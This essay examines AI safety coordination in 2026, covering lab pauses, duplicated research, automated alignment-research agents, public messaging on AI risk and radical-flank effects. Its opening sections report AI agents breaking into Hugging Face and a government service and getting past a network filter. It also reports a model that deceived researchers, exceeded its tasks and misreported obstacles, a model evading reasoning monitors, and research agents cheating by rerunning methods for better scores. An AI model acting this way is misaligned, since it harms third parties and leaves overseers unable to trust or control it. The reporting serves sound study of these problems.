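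OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. In July it found that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had probably broken into Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, during a test. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then limited the model's strongest cyber features to a small group of trusted testers. On September 20 another agent got around a network filter during training, and OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

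At the end of September, OpenAI also canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, told Live Science that the model fell short in keeping within a task's boundaries, getting authorization and communicating with the user.

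In this case, one company held back while its rivals went ahead. It is weaker evidence that companies will hold back when the harm falls on others, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work harms the paying customer first. The company therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel it. The limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber features are a better test, since the likely victims are third parties.

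Canceling a launch also does not prevent harm from a model's use inside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing. Outsiders may not learn of such incidents for some time. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said that on June 18 an OpenAI agent researching health spending gained access to a government statistics service and then to three more systems. Australian authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them.

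OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, about seven weeks after news of the cancellation. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented it as OpenAI's new model for the hardest projects. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had each overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some measures since September. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. OpenAI also cut its main prices by 20% from those of GPT-6 Astra, which Google had undercut.

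OpenAI says it used some of the interval to strengthen its precautions by expanding its monitoring for misbehavior, improving the containment of models in training, and restricting the most permissive cyber settings to a smaller group. The model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults Jain had described in the canceled model. OpenAI released it despite that fault and its greater ability, in some tests, to evade monitors that read its written reasoning.

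## Duplicated effort in AI safety work

Developers can at least see each other's model releases. Safety researchers often learn what another team was doing only when it publishes, and by then both may have spent a year on the same idea. Some overlap would happen by chance alone. Suppose m teams each pick one of n equally good projects at random. The chance that one team passes over a given project is 1 − 1/n, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − 1/n)^m. The expected number of projects that somebody takes up is therefore

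n(1 − (1 − 1/n)^m)

If ten teams each pick one of ten projects independently and at random, they cover 6.5 of them on average. The share covered doesn't improve if the number of projects grows as fast as the number of teams, since 100 teams cover only about 63 of 100 projects.

Real teams usually do worse than this because they don't choose at random. They read the same papers and apply to the same funders, so they tend to agree on which problem matters most. The table shows what happens if each of the ten teams has a 50% chance of choosing the same favorite project and otherwise picks at random from the other nine.

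| How ten teams choose among ten equally valuable projects | Projects attempted | Projects solved, if each attempt succeeds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes a different one | 10 | 3.0 |
| At random | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| An even chance of the favorite, otherwise at random | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| All take the same one | 1 | 0.97 |

Choosing projects at random leaves a third of them untouched but loses only about an eighth of the successes, because a second attempt at the same project can succeed if the first fails.

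### What a second attempt is worth

If each team has a 30% chance of success, a second team on the same project adds 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points, because it helps only when the first fails. On a new project it would add 30. Adding the second team to the first project is therefore better only if that project is worth more than 30/21, or 1.43, times as much as the new one. For a success rate of p, the threshold is 1/(1 − p), which is 1.05 for a project with a 5% chance of success and 5 for one with an 80% chance. Duplication therefore wastes little effort on hard problems but much more on easy ones. The threshold also rises with each additional team. At a 30% success rate, a fifth team is worth adding only if the project is worth 4.2 times as much as the alternative.

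This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If both teams use the same method and the outcome depends only on whether that method works, the second team adds nothing to the chance of success. This is one reason to value variety among teams.

Duplicated work can still check the first team's result. Suppose one in ten proposed safety techniques works, and a study gives a positive result for 80% of working techniques and 5% of useless ones. A technique that passes one study has a 64% chance of working, and one that passes two independent studies has a 97% chance. But teams need to publish their negative results too. If fifteen teams test the same useless technique, there is a 54% chance that at least one gets a positive result. If only teams with positive results publish, the repeated work misleads readers, much as the most optimistic actor decides for the group in the unilateralist's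 curse.

Competition between teams can also produce a result sooner. If two teams would each take a year on average, and each has the same chance of finishing in any given month, the first result arrives after about six months. The six months saved matter if developers need a safety technique before a particular model comes out.

### Hidden dead ends and scientific races

Economists have studied wasted research mainly outside AI safety. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two drug companies that start on the same risky line of research, which has a one-in-six chance of leading to a drug worth $1.4 billion and is otherwise a dead end. Either company can switch to a safer line worth $87 million. Each sees its own failures but not its rival's. A company that discovers the dead end switches without telling anyone, because a rival still working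 on the risky line is not competing for the $87 million.

Because of this secrecy, the rival keeps working on a dead-end line of research. In the model, this wastes an average of 9.6 months for the weaker company and 11.4 for the stronger. Secrecy can also lead the weaker company to abandon a good line, because it hears nothing from its rival, grows more doubtful and gives up after 36 months.

Akcigit and Liu compare this with a planner who sees both companies' results. Under the planner, the companies together spend 11 years and $382 million on the risky line for each successful drug, compared with 14.9 years and $499 million when they keep their failures to themselves. Even if the safer line brings a net profit of only $1, a company still does better by hiding its failure, and the two lose 12% of the value they could have created together.

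Akcigit and Liu calculated these figures from a model rather than measuring them. Their inputs came from reports by the American drug industry's trade association, and no real planner has complete information. The incentive they describe is more credible than the exact size of the loss. They contrast this incentive with the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to work on an unsolved problem on his blog. The 27 contributors posted more than 800 comments, including their wrong turns, and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days.

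Safety researchers who want the whole field to succeed have less reason than a drug company to let a rival waste a year. They may still gain little from writing up a failure, because scientific careers depend on credit, which goes mostly to whoever publishes a discovery first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how this reward for being first affects the quality of research in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which dates each project, groups identical proteins and scores every structure on objective measures of quality.

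Hill and Stein used features that researchers could see in advance to predict how many citations each structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely than those at the 10th to be the object of a race between teams. Scientists also completed the high-percentile structures more than two months faster, but at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

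Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality simply because those proteins are harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The quality of their structures fell less as the importance of the protein rose, which suggests racing is at least part of the cause. In a separate survey experiment covering several fields, researchers who believed a project was highly competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

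Later teams usually recovered most of the lost quality, but improving a structure nearly always takes an entirely new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion has been spent on such improvements since 1971, which implies between 19,000 and 55,000 repeated experiments. Allowing for more uncertainty in the cost of an experiment widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Much of this waste comes from haste, since a more careful first team would have made the later experiment unnecessary.

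Scientific teams that lose a race to publish first get less recognition, but most still publish. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that beaten teams were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21% fewer citations. In the working-paper version, Hill and Stein (2023) reported that these teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Other scientists can then use the second result to check the first.

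### Where AI safety researchers put their effort

Nobody seems to have made a similar measurement for AI safety. Hill and Stein needed comparable discoveries, a way to tell when two teams were working on the same thing, an advance estimate of each project's importance and an objective score for its quality. AI safety has no archive that supplies all of these, so most of the evidence consists of paper counts.

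In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract, and classed 2,182 as AI safety. The share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers a year to about 1,300. Few researchers can read that many, let alone know what other teams will publish next. The count depends on the definition of safety that Silva and Oduro gave the models, and it leaves out the many preprints, blog posts and company reports that never reach a conference.

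The work is also unevenly spread. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), leading AI companies concentrated their safety and reliability research on model testing and alignment (making models behave as intended), and gave little attention to policy or to risks that appear after release. They had also published little on the safety of AI agents by March 2025, sixteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

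Many teams can work on the same topic without duplicating each other. Two teams that test models for deception may be asking different questions, and testing may deserve more researchers than policy does. Judging whether a topic is overcrowded requires some idea of how valuable work on it is. *Expert Survey* (2025) offers a rough guide. Researchers from industry, universities and civil society rated 105 areas of technical work on importance and on how much progress seemed possible. The organizers warn that without such guidance, newcomers and funders may follow the most visible laboratories and crowd out more useful work. But a ranking doesn't show who is already working in an area, which would take some shared record of plans. If ten teams all choose the top project in a ranking of ten, they cover one project, whereas choosing at random would cover about 6.5 on average.

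Teams in different fields may also repeat each other's work without noticing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship in AI safety and in AI ethics, a neighboring field that studies harms such as discrimination. More than 80% of collaborations stay within one field, and a handful of authors provide most of the links between the two. Researchers in both fields care about opaque models and human oversight, so they may be redoing each other's work. However, the co-authorship data don't show whether their research overlaps.

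Silva and Oduro's figures are better evidence of neglected topics than of duplicated work. Direct harm to society comes up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Silva and Oduro argue that the safety field rests on assumptions about whose harm counts as a catastrophe. If they are right, the gap comes from a difference in values, and knowing more about other teams' plans would not fill it. They also found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. A replication is a weak check on the original study if both use the same automated test.

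Overlapping evaluations can be useful. More than one group tested GPT-6.2 Astra's usefulness for biological weapons, which revealed that such tests give conflicting results.

Overlap in policy work is harder to judge. Leading developers each publish a framework that names the dangers they watch for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks differ on the surface but converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere are exceptions, because they also cover discrimination. Nobody seems to have measured how much staff time went into writing the frameworks separately, or whether doing so made them better. There is also no count of duplicated policy papers, and the five overlapping game models of the AI race can't show how common such overlap is.

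### When AI agents do the research

The most direct evidence on how safety researchers choose ideas comes from experiments with AI agents, because the experimenters can record every idea an agent tries. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23.

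In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents worked separately but posted their findings to a shared forum and could copy each other's code. When the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, the group reached 0.97 after five days. Without assigned starting points, the agents "all quickly settled on similar ideas" and scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human result.

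Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families. The agents without assigned starting points soon converged on a few of them, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. By the overlap formula, nine agents choosing at random would have covered about six families. The shared forum did not prevent this overlap and may have increased it.

The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but these leaned toward self-training too, and the results were much worse. Wen and colleagues found this during development and did not test it at full scale. Their main comparison is firmer, though it used only one group of nine agents for each condition.

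In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a similar setup on ten known faults of language models, with five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 working on each. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard, partly to prevent duplication, but they still converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which the agents had read in a shared survey.

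Convergence seems to have done less harm here. Scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed roughly flat or declined slightly. Giving five agents different starting directions written by human researchers did not help, although different starting points had helped a great deal in the earlier experiment. One likely reason is that researchers had already published workable methods for these faults, so the agents were converging on roughly the right methods.

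Another test suggests that the popular approach still kept the agents from a better one in one case out of two. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged novel, the agents did as well or better on the benchmarks they were trying to improve. In a separate audit of the trained models' behavior, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

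The forum may have helped the agents build on each other's work. In a test on sycophancy, they achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it. But Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, and the complete setup scored 29.4% in their test of removing the literature survey. Chance could therefore account for a difference about as large as the forum's apparent effect.

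Human researchers may also converge on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research. On the language model's novelty scale, these ideas scored 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking. The agents' best methods scored 39 and 42 when novelty wasn't required. The scores come from a single model, but they don't suggest that the human researchers were more original.

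Agents also make a second attempt cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's model use and $150 an hour for a human researcher, so a second attempt need not take a team away from another project. But copies of one model probably share blind spots, in which case a second copy's attempt adds less than the 21 points an independent team's would.

Repeated attempts can also produce a high score by luck. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had run the same method again hoping for a better result. They caution that even the best legitimate score is biased upward, because it is the highest of roughly 150 scores.

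The agents' records could still keep researchers from repeating failed ideas. Wen and colleagues point out that scientists typically publish only their successes, while agents automatically log every failure. Other laboratories would benefit only if the company that ran the agents released the logs. Anthropic published the code and data from this experiment, but a company whose failed ideas would help a competitor has the same reason to keep them secret as the drug companies in Akcigit and Liu's model.

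## Conflicting public messages about AI risk

Campaigns contradict each other in front of voters and legislators, whereas research teams seldom notice when they repeat each other's work. In 2025 and 2026, Americans heard widely different advice from people who all said they worried about AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build superintelligence because it would kill everyone. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier development. In March 2026, protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco office made the milder demand that company heads commit to a pause if everyone else does. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put attendance at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for a framework that could slow development. Amodei wants compulsory safety tests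 and limits on chip sales to China, while the companies behind the open-weight letter want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

Other people want more attention on the harm AI does now. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, complained in 2025 that the safety debate was "often privileging abstract future scenarios over pressing sociotechnical harms". Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He sees these issues as symptoms of a few investors and executives gathering enormous unchecked power, which also worries people who fear extinction.

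Only some of these demands are incompatible. Congress can't ban superintelligence and also try to reach it before China, but it can test models, protect children from chatbots and retrain workers in the same year. Even so, the disagreement might lower trust in experts, or the messages might draw attention away from each other. One group's blunder might also discredit the others.

### Disagreement and trust

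Most voters can't check a claim about superintelligence, so they have to judge the people who make it. When two experts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a listener who can't tell which has good reason to trust both a little less on that point. The contradiction gives no reason to doubt what they agree on. But agreement is weak evidence if the experts share the same errors, as laboratories do when they rely on the same faulty test. Groups that agree on a single public message may therefore sound more convincing even if the message is no more likely to be true.

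Real listeners may not be this discerning. The main experiments on AI messages showed each participant one kind of headline, or asked people to choose among slogans, so they don't measure how contradictory messages affect trust. Polls offer a rough indication, because if contradictory advice had confused the public, many people would presumably have no opinion or make inconsistent choices. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 1,007 likely American voters chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI.

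| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The answers consistently place standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. However, the institute recruited its sample through opt-in web panels, and its description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, which few people would oppose. Across eight wordings, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%.

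Two honest campaigns could still mislead a legislator with this poll. One could report that 63% of voters chose a ban and the other that only 21% did, though both figures come from the same people on the same two days. Support for banning local data centers also depended on the alternative offered. A ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, but by only 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

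Experts have also tried to give the public a single message. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, which suggests that the statement didn't lead many people to look further into the subject.

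### Competition for attention

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who share this view think talk of extinction distracts from biased software, false information and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. One group saw five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, another saw headlines about its present harms, a third saw headlines about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely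 those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The strongest sign that they distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had seen them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people, those who had seen the catastrophe headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference well within the range of chance. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

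The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because a participant can rate two dangers as high, but a legislative committee has to decide which hearing to hold. The participants also saw the headlines only once, while campaigns last for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide documented harms.

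To show that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms, a critic would have to establish several causal links. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), one is that such talk increases hype and investment, and another is that the hype then draws effort away from present harms. A simpler explanation for the first link is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. The second is also doubtful, since AI companies have lately shown strong concern about immediate harms that could hurt their brands.

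AI may compete for public attention mainly with issues outside AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the Seismic Foundation, where some of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents considered the use of AI less of a problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when suicides linked to chatbots became prominent in the press. The timing suggests that a present harm increased interest in rules for AI in general rather than crowding it out, though search figures can't show what the searchers wanted.

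### Tests of messages on AI risk

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025 they gave 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth out of six.

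The results give some support to using different arguments for different audiences. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to warnings about weapons of mass destruction. But messages about jobs and children did well in nearly every group, so a campaign with money for only one message would lose little by choosing either.

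A theme's score could depend heavily on a single message. One about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real pulled down the whole mental-health theme, which scored about average without it. A weak message may also have lowered the score of the extinction theme. The method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show whether a low-ranked message is ineffective or just less effective than the rest. Participants also didn't have to take any action, such as signing a petition. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom connected the worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

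The ranking and the AI Policy Institute's poll, in which 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it, can both be true, because people can agree that a danger is serious while caring more about something else. Agreeing in a survey also takes little effort.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should rally people around jobs and children, and that the pressure will also produce measures against the larger dangers. The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that it will. He told Transformer that a popular movement might end up dropping the issue of extinction, since the causes that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centers, don't always make good policy. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organized groups that turn up will shape the law. Who is right depends partly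 on which laws the movement wants. A local ban may only move a data center to the next county, but compulsory testing before release, which 71% supported in the institute's poll, could catch both present and future dangers.

Other campaigners think people reject the extinction message mainly because they have never heard it properly. Gabriel Alfour created a campaign for the group ControlAI to tell legislators about the danger directly. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) says that most legislators and ordinary people don't know about extinction risk, while policy groups treat the problem as one of persuasion and so worry too much about looking respectable. *The current bottleneck is political will*, by the head of a think tank that does similar work, complains that policymakers still worry about the wrong risks. Both writers have an interest in the conclusion,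 as the think tank's head admits. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the opposite advice in its title.

These quarrels reflect a common complaint in 2026 that the safety movement is losing the communications war. Some supporters blame allies who attached many caveats to Yudkowsky and Soares's book when it came out. Others point to money. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Transformer attributes the problem to the safety field mostly talking to itself.

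The public hasn't taken the industry's side, though. In the institute's poll, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup poll from October 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. The movement's weakness is that voters who agree with it care more about other things. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mostly determine the policy, so the industry's money has more influence.

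### Can a radical group help a moderate one?

When one organization behaves outrageously, others in its movement may suffer by association or look reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call the second outcome a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, that tested for this effect.

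In the first experiment, participants read about an animal rights group whose aims and tactics were either moderate or radical. The radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with animal blood. Participants then read about a second, peaceful group, described the same way in every case. Radical tactics cut average support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, but raised support for the peaceful group from 5.01 to 5.25. The second experiment used climate groups, and the radical one damaged property and threw stones at cars. Support for the peaceful group rose from 69.3 to 73.2. Both gains were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants' support for the wider cause did not fall.

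Radical aims had no such effect. People supported the peaceful group about equally whether the other group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year or phase out some uses over 15 years. This weakens the hope that a call to ban superintelligence makes compulsory testing look moderate, because the leading advocates of a ban have radical aims but mostly pursue them through books, speeches and small peaceful protests. Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design favored a positive effect, because participants read about the second group right after the first. With more time between the two, people might have transferred their dislike from one group to the other.

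The best-known field evidence concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licenses. For a week in November 2022, it blockaded the M25, the motorway around London. *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) reports that in a nationally representative survey before and after the blockade, support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate organization, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) later published the findings in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, but among people who already had little sympathy for moderate groups, those who became more aware tended to support climate policies less. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, and the UN's annual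 climate summit opened the day before the blockade began, so the blockade may not have caused these changes.

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, say that surveys around real events have supported the effect only "to a very small extent". They find that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public against Britain's net zero target, and that it helped force politicians to address new drilling licenses. Its effect on support for the climate movement was unclear. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the UK. Extreme protests alienated participants from the activists, but there was no evidence that they harmed the wider movement.

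Berglund and colleagues also give the clearest evidence that messages compete for attention. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a march at least a hundred times larger than Just Stop Oil's biggest protest, but newspapers gave more space that month to Just Stop Oil's small disruptions. That coverage was mostly about the disruption. A news database filed the articles mainly under civil unrest and crime, with almost as many under tennis as under climate change.

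### Violence and blame

On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who was allegedly trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters, and reportedly found a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written about the risk of extinction from AI and, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. Within two days, police arrested two other people over shots fired at the house. They reportedly had no connection with him.

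PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". CAIS hired the campaigner John Sherman to direct its public engagement and parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the laboratories shut.

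Nobody seems to have measured what the attack did to the movement's reputation. Many strangers praised the attack online, but people who post such comments are a poor sample of the public. The AI Policy Institute's poll two months later found large majorities for oversight, so the attack did not turn most voters against regulation. A smaller loss of support can't be ruled out without an earlier poll that used the same wording, and the institute's poll did not measure voters' opinions of the campaigners.

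The radical flank experiments don't settle the matter either. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates gain more when they openly separate themselves from radicals, as PauseAI did, and that they may lose if opponents persuade the public that the two are one group. Opponents can do this more easily because a suspect posted on PauseAI's server.

### Too alike or too scattered

Sherman thinks AI safety consists of separate groups that need to be connected. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht argues nearly the opposite, that safety organizations are so alike that outsiders treat them as one group and blame each for the others' mistakes.

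Leicht traces this to the movement's early success. A few funders, above all Open Philanthropy, chose which organizations to start, and a few universities and training programs supplied the staff. The organizations came to share policies as well as methods, since many of them combine research, advice to officials and public campaigning. His main example is SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI developers that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Some organizations put all their effort into it, he writes, and when it backfired, most of the others suffered too.

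Suppose ten organizations each have a 5% chance of a serious blunder in a given year. Each has a 5% chance of being blamed if the public holds it responsible only for its own blunders, but about a 40% chance if the public blames all ten for any of them. Shared blame also creates a unilateralist situation, because any one organization can risk the reputation of all ten, and the one most optimistic about a risky campaign will launch it.

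Leicht proposes making the organizations really different from one another, so that a failed gamble hurts mainly the organization that took it. Some would be openly Republican, and others would ally with labor unions. Some would only report what scientists agree on and leave campaigning to others, because opponents find it easy to dismiss experts who are close to advocates. He wants the organizations to disagree in public, and says the disagreements must be sincere because pretended ones seldom convince anyone. This would explain why he supports bold experiments here but warns elsewhere against a mass movement. As long as outsiders see one movement, a clumsy popular campaign could discredit the experts.

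His evidence consists of cases, and he overstates one of them. He calls Extinction Rebellion's protests "provably counterproductive", but studies of its successor, Just Stop Oil, don't support so strong a claim. He has better support for saying that organizations fear shared blame, as CAIS's quick break with Sherman suggests.

Unbundling would also add to the contradictory advice that voters and legislators hear. An organization can't show that it is independent of other organizations without disagreeing with them about something, and a legislator who wants an excuse to do nothing can then quote one against another. The organizations that report only the scientific consensus would have to limit this damage, and they could do so only if campaigners and funders didn't interfere with them. But Leicht concedes that many safety organizations have to choose between the same few funders and no money.

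## When independent action is worth its costs

Leicht's complaint that AI safety has too few funders points to an advantage of having many. A researcher whose idea one funder rejects can take it to another, so a good idea can survive one person's bad judgment, but a bad idea also gets a second chance. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) work out when this trade-off is worthwhile. They compare a market, or "polyarchy", in which any of several firms can launch a project, with a bureaucracy, or "hierarchy", in which every level has to approve it. The market's rule, under which one approval is enough, is the kind that gives rise to the unilateralist's curse.

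### Projects that divide the evaluators

Suppose two evaluators judge each project independently, and each is right 84.1% of the time for both good and bad projects, like the single laboratory in the earlier example.

| Who decides | Good projects that go ahead | Bad projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Either of two evaluators | 97.5% | 29.2% |
| Both evaluators together | 70.8% | 2.5% |

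The two rules give the same result whenever the evaluators agree. They differ only when one approves and the other objects, which happens with probability 2 × 0.841 × 0.159, or 26.7%, whether the project is good or bad. Letting either evaluator decide, instead of requiring both, therefore adds 26.7% of the good projects and 26.7% of the bad ones. If a is the probability that a project is good, G the gain from a good project and L the loss from a bad one, the change is worth

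0.267 × [aG − (1 − a)L]

The any-one-suffices rule is therefore better exactly when aG > (1 − a)L, that is, when the average project would be worth doing even if nobody evaluated it. One approval and one objection from equally reliable evaluators cancel out, so a divided verdict adds no information.

The same test applies to larger groups choosing between these two rules, but choosing the wrong rule does more harm because the rules give different results more often. With five evaluators, they differ for 57.8% of projects, the same figure as the chance of a harmful release given earlier.

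The test changes if evaluators are better at recognizing one kind of project than the other. Suppose each approves 70% of good projects and only 5% of bad ones. Two such evaluators disagree about 42% of the good projects but only 9.5% of the bad ones. The any-one-suffices rule is then better unless the expected loss, (1 − a)L, is more than 4.4 times the expected gain, aG, so adding strict reviewers is safer than adding lenient ones.

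Suppose an experiment on a new safety technique costs $50,000, and one idea in ten gives a result worth $2 million. The expected gain per idea is 0.1 × $1.95 million, or $195,000, and the expected loss is 0.9 × $50,000, or $45,000. If two funders each judge ideas correctly 84.1% of the time, the field earns an average of $177,000 per idea when either can fund it alone and $137,000 when both must agree. Requiring agreement earns less than funding every idea without evaluating it, which would earn an average of $150,000.

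Independent action can be harder to justify when it means publishing a powerful model's parameters. Suppose nine such releases in ten do 1 unit of good, and the tenth does 30 units of harm that nobody can undo. Publishing every model would then have an expected gain of 0.9 and an expected loss of 3 per release. If either of two developers can publish, the average result is about zero. If both must agree, it is 0.56. Letting either developer publish would be better if the harm were less than nine times the benefit. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The dispute over open weights is largely about the probability and size of the harm.

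### Higher standards and committees

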